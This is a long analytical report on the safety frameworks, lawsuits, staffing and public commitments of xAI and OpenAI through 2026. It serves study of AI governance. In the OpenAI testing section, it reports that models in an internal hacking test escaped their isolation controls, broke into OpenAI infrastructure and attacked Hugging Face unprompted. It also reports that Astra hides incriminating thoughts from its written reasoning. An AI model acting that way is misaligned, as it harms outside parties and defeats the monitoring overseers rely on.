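xAI has revised the framework at least twice since August 2025. In the December 2025 edition, xAI (2025) kept the same two limits but adopted California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, which begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The company added a review of test results and safeguards before release. It also said it would check for risks such as a model evading oversight before using that model widely inside the company. But it kept a clause from the earlier versions that allows a release if the expected benefits outweigh the risk that a test has identified.

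In the edition of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) goes further, making a risk assessment "a precondition for release" and promising to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The edition covers the risk that people lose the ability to direct or shut down a model, and the risk of large-scale manipulation. xAI also plans a full assessment at least once a year, and now considers state-sponsored as well as independent thieves in its security planning.

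However, the rules on release no longer contain a numerical limit. The old limit, that a model lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions, was weak, but an outsider could have checked it. Release now depends on whether xAI finds the risk acceptable, which nobody outside the company can check. The passage that calls loss of control speculative remains.

xAI wrote the December edition to comply with a California law on frontier AI, and much of the June edition follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Given the timing, regulation explains the improvements at least as well as Musk's fear of extinction does, although xAI might have done something without these rules.

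### Sexualised images and the lawsuits

In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools to create and edit images with Grok, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. By January, users were making realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children. KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI responded by restricting image generation to paying users.

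California's attorney general opened an investigation and on 16 January demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). More than 30 American attorneys general wrote to the company that month, demanding that it explain how it would stop Grok from making such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X control whether Grok can edit their content (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*).

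The city of Baltimore sued in March, after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had absorbed xAI. SpaceX has since renamed its AI business twice, most recently to SpaceX Super Intelligence. As it prepared to go public, SpaceX listed Grok's "spicy" mode among the risks to investors, Edser reports.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. Its complaint cites published instructions in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Virginia also alleges that after xAI announced new restrictions in January, people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website.

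New Mexico sued xAI and Musk personally on 1 December. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) describes an 83-page complaint with six claims, including unfair trade practices, exploitation of children's data and public nuisance. The state says Grok generated dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, including real children. It also alleges that xAI used photographs from X to train Grok without notice or consent, and that the companies designed Grok to attract children under 13. The state seeks a jury trial, $5,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and the profits from the conduct.

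New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly told xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to producing child abuse images, sometimes without being asked, and that management dismissed or ignored them. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) reports that the state describes years of warnings. The state's announcement does not give their dates, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), and no court has tested the claim.

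In January Musk denied knowing of any nude images of minors made with Grok and put the number at "literally zero", according to Bot Mutiny. In response to the Virginia and Oregon suits, xAI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf) reports that xAI had already sued a man in July, accusing him of turning ordinary photographs into sexual ones.

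xAI accepts in its statement that people misused Grok. The courts still have to decide whether xAI knew beforehand, whether it weakened the safeguards on purpose, and whether it misled the public about the repairs.

### What outside reviewers found

Reviewers for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no continuing work on existential safety, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research, which is worrying because a model with that ability might help build a more capable successor with little human supervision. The reviewers also found no procedure that connected a breach of xAI's limits to a decision about release.

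The finding about the safety team is the least certain of the three. xAI did not return the institute's survey, and outsiders would have trouble detecting a team that publishes little. Hendrycks's remark about dangerous-capability tests suggests that someone at the company was running them.

The framework in force at the time supports the finding about the limits. xAI called its two numbers criteria for deployment, but it gave no consequence for missing them, wrote that the need for safeguards "may depend" on test results, and allowed benefits to outweigh risks. Nothing in the document prohibited releasing a model that failed the lying test. The June framework, published four weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, partly addresses this criticism by requiring xAI to judge the risks acceptable before it releases a model.

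xAI has also become more open about its tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) came out in September 2025, a month after the late card for Grok 4, and describes tests from before the release. In November xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) included a result that was slightly unflattering. Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 per cent of the requests it should have refused, depending on whether it reasoned first, when Grok 4 had answered almost none. A company that published cards purely for show might have left that out.

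xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covered malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation. None of its assessments of dangerous capabilities concerned AI research, which fits what the reviewers found.

That gap has since narrowed. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section called "R&D enablement", and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a longer one with three tests. These sections may serve marketing as well as safety, since a high score on AI research would concern a safety team but appeal to customers who want help with engineering. Both cards also use the word "safeguards" in the titles of their cybersecurity sections but not in the titles of these sections. Even so, outsiders can now examine the results.

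xAI makes a stronger claim about biology. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 did best among the models tested on BioSecBench-Refusal, a set of tasks from the biology software company LatchBio. The tasks measure whether a model refuses dangerous work that someone has disguised as ordinary research, and whether it still completes the ordinary kind. Grok 4.6 was the only one to score above 50 per cent on both. This is a real achievement on a difficult problem, and it counts against the idea that xAI ignores catastrophic misuse. It is also one test that the company chose to publicise, and a score just above 50 per cent would leave many dangerous requests unrefused.

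### From present harms to catastrophic ones

In 2017, Musk distinguished harms to particular people, such as those from faulty drugs and bad food, from harms to society as a whole. By that classification, the sexualised images and the "MechaHitler" posts belong in the first group. The images did terrible harm to the people in them, and the posts were ugly, but neither threatened civilisation. A company might be careless about such harms and still take care to prevent plagues and runaway AI.

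In the index, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both received a C- for current harms and an F for existential safety, so a passable record on the first doesn't guarantee one on the second. None of the nine companies did badly on current harms and well on existential safety, though nine companies are too few to establish a rule.

Some of xAI's conduct may reflect a choice about content. Virginia describes the weak safeguards as a feature. If that is right, they show that xAI wanted users who like "spicy" material, but they reveal little about whether it could stop someone from making a pathogen. Defenders of xAI can also argue that many refusals are only for show, because the forbidden information is easy to find online, and that a lab isn't negligent for omitting them.

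That defence fails for sexual images of children, which xAI had undertaken to prevent, though it works for rude jokes and perhaps for some chemistry. The Grok 4 card of August 2025 lists child sexual abuse material, along with biological and chemical weapons, among the requests that xAI's filters reject. Those filters protected a chatbot, and the image tools came later, so the failure in January does not show that the weapons filters were broken. But xAI apparently did not notice in time that the new product needed the same protection.

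The images also tested one of xAI's precautions against loss of control. In both 2025 editions of its final framework, xAI wrote that it monitors Grok's public conversations on X and responds rapidly when risks appear, and it counted this as reducing catastrophic risk. The January images appeared on X in large numbers, and anyone could see what was wrong with them, but xAI's early response was to limit the tool to paying customers. A model that had learned to deceive its developers would be much harder to spot, and someone planning an attack with Grok's help would use a private chat. If monitoring X did not work quickly here, there is little reason to rely on it for those dangers.

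So the images are moderate evidence about catastrophic risk, and they mostly show how xAI launches products and reacts when something goes wrong. The company's own documents contain better evidence of neglect, such as a limit that permits a model to lie almost half the time. New Mexico's allegation about ignored warnings could tie the images more closely to catastrophic risk, because managers who dismissed their own staff about images of children would probably also have dismissed a colleague who was worried about a virus.

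## Who set the priority of safety inside xAI

Former employees disagree about who was responsible for xAI's weak safety record. Devin Kim, an engineer, says Musk asked for proper safety testing and Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, ignored him. Two others, who spoke anonymously, say xAI neglected safety. One of them says Musk himself wanted fewer restrictions on Grok because he saw safety as a kind of censorship.

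If Kim is right, Musk's concern did not reach his managers. If the employee who blames Musk is right, Musk strongly shaped xAI's daily practice, but through his dislike of censorship rather than his fear of extinction.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim came to xAI in 2024 from Scale AI, where he had worked on trust and safety systems. At xAI he led the tools and infrastructure that staff used to refine Grok after its initial training. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his central claim, that Musk expected appropriate safety testing but Ba, Kim's supervisor, flouted Musk's directives.

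Kim says he told his supervisors in several reports that Grok discriminated against some racial groups and favoured others. He also worried that Grok could tell people how to make bombs or biological weapons. Kim alleges that Ba was dismissive and said, "AI will kill us all anyway," according to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026).

Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid safety testing that European Union rules required for Grok Code 1, a model for programmers, and that Ba would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse. Kim planned to present his safety findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that Kim says Ba met him before the presentation and fired him without a clear explanation.

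Kim wants compensatory and punitive damages, and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully. Neither the companies nor Ba immediately answered reporters' questions about the suit. No court had tested the claims when the suit became public in June, and no ruling has been reported since.

Kim's lawyers present his worries as legal warnings, arguing that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They have a reason to do so, because a retaliation claim is stronger if the employee complained about lawbreaking rather than poor judgement. They also call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because Grok later produced sexualised images. But the concerns that news reports describe were about racial bias and weapons, so the images don't confirm them.

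A week before Kim sued, the Center for AI Safety announced that he would be its president (CAIS, 2026). Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, became xAI's safety adviser in 2023 for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). The appointment suggests that Kim's interest in safety is real. It also gives him a reason to say he lost his job over it, and perhaps a reason to go easy on Musk, whom Hendrycks had advised. There is no evidence that this affected what Kim wrote, and blaming Musk would probably have brought the suit even more attention, since SpaceX planned to go public three days later.

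### What other former employees said

In February 2026, two people who had recently left xAI spoke to The Verge. One called safety "a dead org" at the company. He said Grok had turned towards sexual content partly because xAI had let its safety team go, and that little review of the models remained beyond basic filters for content such as child sexual abuse material.

The second said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that engineers pushed changes straight into the public product, for a long time without human review. He said Musk wanted Grok to be "more unhinged" because Musk more or less equated safety with censorship. In his view, people survived at xAI by keeping quiet and doing what Musk wanted.

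*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes these accounts at length. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness* and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* also report them. All three rely on The Verge, so despite the wide coverage, the accounts still come from only two people, whom nobody outside can question.

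Both employees were also frustrated that xAI kept copying its competitors, so they may have exaggerated. "Zero safety" can't be literally true, because the first employee described some filters and xAI had published test results for several models. The claim about Musk's motive is more plausible, since Musk had long complained in public about politically correct AI. But the second employee was describing what he thought Musk believed, and he did not cite an order to remove a particular safeguard.

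### The departures of early 2026

Ba announced on 10 February that he was leaving, a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu, who had led xAI's reasoning team, announced his own departure. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba had led both research and safety. Holding both roles is awkward even for a conscientious manager, because the head of research wants to release a model and the head of safety sometimes has to object.

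By then, six of xAI's twelve founders had left. Kyle Kosic moved to OpenAI in 2024, Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025, and Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons. Babuschkin and Wu were the two founders who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but neither is known to have left over safety. Babuschkin started a venture capital firm, and Nolan describes the reasons for the departures in general as unclear.

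xAI also lost people who worked on safety day to day. Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour, had both left by February.

Musk said some of the exits were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". At a staff meeting on 11 February, he divided xAI into four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and an AI software company called Macrohard. The Verge noticed that his new organisation chart did not show a safety team. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him telling staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." Musk made the meeting public, so the evidence of his emphasis on speed doesn't rely on people who might misremember it or hold a grievance.

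### Is safety everyone's job?

When thezvi posted some of the former employees' remarks on X, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". He contrasted this with a "fake department with no power" that exists to reassure outsiders. He added that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team, and that Tesla makes the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket.

Musk did not deny that xAI lacked a safety team or address the claim that engineers released changes without review. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found that xAI had no meaningful safety team, and his answer supports that finding. Without his answer, the finding would depend largely on how little xAI had told the reviewers.

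He has a point about fake departments, which are a standard example of decoupling. A safety team that can't delay a launch may exist only for show. A separate team can also lead other engineers to treat danger as someone else's problem, even though the people who build a model are often the first to see it behave strangely.

However, a company could give a powerless safety department more authority, and Musk doesn't explain why abolishing it would be better. As thezvi argues, companies also want everyone to care about security and legal compliance, yet they still employ people whose main job is one or the other. Some safety work also needs specialists, since an engineer who improves Grok's voice probably can't tell whether an answer about virology would help someone make a pathogen. An engineer with a launch next week also has a strong reason to hope that a worrying test result is a mistake.

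The comparison with Musk's other companies is weak. According to thezvi, Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, while SpaceX has one team for flight safety and another for mission assurance. Tesla's team may mainly protect workers, in which case it is little evidence of how the company makes safe cars. SpaceX's teams are better evidence against the comparison because they deal with the danger Musk was talking about.

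Failures can also be harder to detect in AI models than in rockets. Everyone can see a rocket explode, and NASA examines a spacecraft closely before putting astronauts on board, but a model that has learned to deceive its testers may show no sign of it. SpaceX's record is less impressive on dangers that are harder to see. According to Claims Journal, Reuters found in 2023 that at least 600 injuries to SpaceX workers had gone unreported, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency. SpaceX has defended its safety record in court filings and elsewhere.

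Kim's job was to run research tools, but he treated safety as part of it, writing reports about racial bias and preparing a safety presentation for the leadership. If his allegations are true, xAI fired him for this. Shared responsibility for safety does little good if a manager can fire the people who take it seriously. A safety team that did not report to Ba might have given Kim somewhere else to take his concerns.

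### Could both accounts be true?

Musk may have wanted some kinds of safety more than others. He could have expected xAI to test whether Grok would help someone build a biological weapon, while also wanting it to be ruder, more sexual and less inclined to refuse. Kim's account of the testing and the anonymous employees' account of the content would then both be right. Racial bias doesn't fit clearly into either category, because an engineer who tried to correct it could easily seem to be making Grok politically correct.

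According to eWeek, Musk's directives were to follow the law and put safety processes in place, which almost any chief executive would say. The news reports don't include the wording or date of these directives, or what Musk did if he learned that Ba had ignored them. Ba stayed for about five months after Kim's dismissal, and in his farewell he thanked Musk and promised to remain a friend of the team. Neither man has said that Musk pushed Ba out for neglecting safety.

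It is also unclear how Musk could have failed to notice. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that he is "a big believer in skip-level meetings", in which his managers' staff report to him directly, without preparation. If Musk had held such meetings at xAI and asked about safety, someone in Kim's position could have told him what was happening. Perhaps he didn't ask, or perhaps staff were too frightened to answer, as the second anonymous employee's remark about survival suggests.

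Musk also told Patel that he sets deadlines he expects to miss half the time. A manager with such a deadline and a general instruction to test properly will often have to choose between them. If Musk notices a late model immediately but rarely or never notices a skipped test, the manager will probably skip the test. Ba could then have disobeyed Musk's stated policy while doing what Musk rewarded, and Musk would still bear much of the responsibility.

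Ba may have meant his alleged remark as a joke, or he may never have made it. But someone who sincerely believes that AI will kill everyone anyway has no reason to spend a week on testing. How careful a person is should depend on how much they think care would reduce the danger. A manager who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and thinks testing would lower it to 3 has a better reason to test than one who puts it at 90 per cent and thinks testing would make no difference.

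Musk shares some of this fatalism. He told Patel that he doesn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. But he thinks developers can try to give such an AI good values, and he praised Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. So he believes some precautions help, but he has much less reason to value those meant to keep AI under human control.

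### What happened after Ba left

If Ba was the obstacle, xAI's safety practice should have improved after February 2026, when Musk no longer had to work through him. The table lists the evidence alongside other changes that could explain it.

| Period | Evidence about safety practice | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to early February 2026, with Ba | Model cards appeared more promptly; image tools launched with weak safeguards | New California law on frontier AI |
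| Mid-February to early June 2026, without Ba | No safety team on the organisation chart; no reply to the AI Safety Index survey; Grok 4.20 card without tests of AI research ability | SpaceX merger; departures of founders and safety staff; preparations for SpaceX's stock-market listing |
| From late June 2026, without Ba | Risk assessment required before release; cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cover AI research | European code of practice; lawsuits |

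The first four months after Ba's departure do not support Kim's account. The Future of Life Institute sent out its survey ten weeks after he left, and for the first time xAI did not return it. xAI's grade also fell, but this is weaker evidence because the reviewers assessed Grok 4.1, which xAI released while Ba was still there. Four months may also be too short to rebuild a neglected safety programme.

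The record is better from late June onwards, but Ba's departure can't explain all of the improvement, because disclosure had begun to improve before he left. xAI might also have adopted the June framework because of the European code, regardless of who led research.

The effect of Ba's departure is hard to isolate because so much else changed at xAI in 2026. SpaceX had acquired the company just before he left, and by March Musk was rebuilding it from the ground up, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026). By June Musk was the only founder left. Dozens of engineers and specialists had also left, and Musk had brought in staff from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. One of them, Jack Garabedian, took over the team of several hundred experts who help train Grok, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to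 Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports.

The loss of the safety staff is the most difficult complication. If Ba had been blocking their work, his departure would have let them do it, but Stark and Chen had already left. Safety might not have improved because hardly anyone remained to work on it. Kim's lawsuit also complicates the later period, since he filed it three weeks before the new framework and xAI had an obvious interest in looking careful.

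The evidence slightly favours the view that Musk's own priorities shaped xAI's safety practice. If Ba had thwarted Musk's orders on safety, Musk would have had good reason to appoint a strong safety team once Ba left. Instead, Musk reorganised the company for speed and dismissed such teams as fake. Kim could still be right about what Ba did in 2025, because both Ba and Musk may have given safety little priority.

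Kim's case may produce better evidence than a comparison of dates. If Musk put his directives in writing, they would show whether he asked for specific tests or only told staff to obey the law. Messages about Grok Code 1 might show whether Ba hid from Musk his alleged attempt to avoid the European tests, or whether Musk knew and did not object.

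## OpenAI: early warnings of extinction and later safety commitments

Musk had already helped start OpenAI in 2015, with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and several researchers, because he feared AI. He gave the lab $38 million over its first few years.

Earlier that year Altman had described his fears in a blog essay, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and wrote that surviving it "may not be possible". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He expected that a machine might get rid of people without malice, as casually as they wash bacteria off their hands, because it needed the resources they use for some unrelated goal of its own.

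Altman gave no probability, so his fear can't be compared numerically with Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. But his wording and OpenAI's promises can still be tracked over time.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in its 2018 charter it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

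It would be hard to hold OpenAI to this promise, because OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are to building AGI, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The promise also covers only safety-conscious rivals, so if a reckless company were about to build AGI, OpenAI would have no duty to stop and might feel obliged to hurry. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI committed to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because it thought advocacy alone would not be enough. Together, these passages describe a lab that intends to compete until AGI is close and then, under certain conditions, stop competing.

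OpenAI later listed the promise among the features of its structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI said would reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. OpenAI has since restructured into a for-profit company.

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, points out that the company dropped the word "safely" from its stated mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates the cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the 2018 charter opens with nearly the same sentence, also without "safely", so the cut is weaker evidence of a change in attitude than Gioino's headline suggests.

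The missing promise to stop for a rival is more significant. It was in OpenAI's charter, but none of the five principles that Altman (2026) listed for the company in *Our principles* that April involves stopping for a rival. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside, which may be premature because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could apply in more situations than the charter's promise, since it doesn't require a rival to be ahead. But Altman doesn't specify what would trigger such a period or say that OpenAI would be the one to stop.

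The charter's condition could also more plausibly be met now than in 2018. Anthropic builds models as capable as OpenAI's and gets better safety grades from outside experts. If OpenAI regards Anthropic as safety-conscious, it should be able to say how close Anthropic must be to AGI for the promise to apply.

### From extinction to a "ring of power"

In 2015 Altman thought superhuman machines were "probably still somewhat far away". By September 2024 he thought they might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two thousand days from then would be early 2030. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "close" to building superintelligence. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and robots to make AI much cheaper (Jackson, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*).

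Altman's public tone became calmer as the date came closer. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but his later warnings have been more about people than machines. In April 2026 he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is for nobody to have the ring. In *Our principles* he gives an example of catastrophic harm, a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. But he also writes that the future "won't be all bad or all good", a much milder view than that AI threatens humanity's existence.

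He may have changed his mind for good reasons. He describes OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, its 2019 language model, as "a misplaced worry" that led the company to its present strategy of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. That experience is relevant to the misuse of weak models, but it has little bearing on the 2015 argument, which was about machines far more capable than people. Nobody could have tested it on GPT-2.

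Altman's role has changed too. In 2015 he was writing on his blog and had no AI company to run. As a chief executive, he now has to consider customers, investors and lawyers. His public statements alone can't show whether he is less afraid or only more guarded.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI first published a safety framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

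Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

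Before a release, staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses, to see what it can do. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing further or adding protection.

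The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. Altman can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision through its safety committee.

One argument for this arrangement is that somebody has to decide, and a panel shouldn't be able to block a launch just by failing to reach a conclusion. OpenAI also records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. But the person who can overrule the group is also responsible for revenue, and OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public when he overrules it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing this power altogether.

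The override makes Altman's personal beliefs unusually important. If he still fears what he feared in 2015, he can stop a launch that his advisers would allow. But the framework gives them no way to stop a launch he wants without the board.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

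To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a pathogen, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks only 10. Anyone determined to make the pathogen will use the competitor's model. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent fewer attacks but inconvenience just as many honest biologists.

However, OpenAI could then drop to blocking 50 and still be well ahead of the competitor. The condition about overall risk might rule this out, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. If every lab had the same clause, all the others would measure themselves against the least careful one. The requirement to announce any change is the best part of the clause, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause.

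Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI announced it, and noted an earlier rule against releasing models above "medium risk". OpenAI has dropped that rule, but it allows the release of a High model only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, so the change is less damning than it sounds.

The 2018 charter and the 2025 clause cover opposite cases, so the clause does not reverse the charter. In 2018 OpenAI offered to give up its position for the sake of safety if a careful rival got ahead. In 2025 it reserved the right to respond to a careless rival's lead by giving up some safety.

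### Testing and the summer of 2026

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, though its grade was a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Two reviewers thought its tests covered the widest range of risks, and the panel credited it for working with a variety of outside testers. OpenAI pays some of those testers, which limits their independence.

The same reviewers criticised OpenAI because outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so others may do the same or worse without anybody knowing. The criticism is still serious because an AI agent with access to a lab's own systems can do damage before its public release.

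Something close to this happened within weeks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal hacking test, with their safeguards reduced, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, attacked and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that the models were still trying to complete a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

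OpenAI then slowed its own work while discovering that Astra, its next flagship model, might be its first to reach the Critical level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
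| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities |

These precautions required substantial resources. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some evidence that the extra work helped. In a test based on the incident, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning,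 which makes it harder to monitor.

Still, only 27 days passed between the first public warning about Astra and its release. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a pause only for work that fell short of its new rules, and Astra's formal rating came after those rules were in place. That may satisfy the framework's wording, since OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending a halt. But OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it released Astra before finishing the revision. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it thinks labs should produce before they continue training.

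The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle the separate subjects, but they disagree about whether a team remains. It matters more whether anyone still has the time and authority to consider the risks together.

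### Calls for regulation

OpenAI asks governments to regulate its industry. In its policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all concern openness about catastrophic risks and developer accountability. It also wants Congress to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the most capable models. In October it urged governments to act quickly and promised proposals for "pacing the frontier". It had already endorsed an option to slow development if others did too.

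OpenAI has been less supportive of some bills. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set such rules.

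OpenAI makes the federal argument again in its 2026 agenda. Once Congress passes a comprehensive framework, OpenAI wants it to override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI argues that common standards reduce fragmentation, and a company could fairly complain if fifty states required fifty different reports. Whether the public would be safer depends on what Congress passes. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would leave OpenAI with fewer obligations than it has now.

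In its agenda, OpenAI also asks for less than Altman's early fears would seem to require. It asks for mandatory government tests but doesn't ask that the government be able to block a model that fails them.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that reassuring messages from OpenAI's leaders did not match the company's commercial conduct or its position on legislation. The reviewers received their evidence on the day OpenAI published the agenda, so they probably judged the company's earlier record. The agenda addresses part of their criticism, but supporting SB 53 was easy by then because California had already enacted it.

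### What the trial decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He said he had paid for a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, and that the others had turned it into a business without his knowledge. His co-founders replied that he had known of their plans all along, according to PBS.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. After 11 days of testimony and arguments, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that jurors found he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put him outside the three-year limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan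 Public (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, but Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

The verdict weakens Musk's claim that the restructuring took him by surprise, but it does not prove that OpenAI kept its founding promises. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended before the jurors could consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

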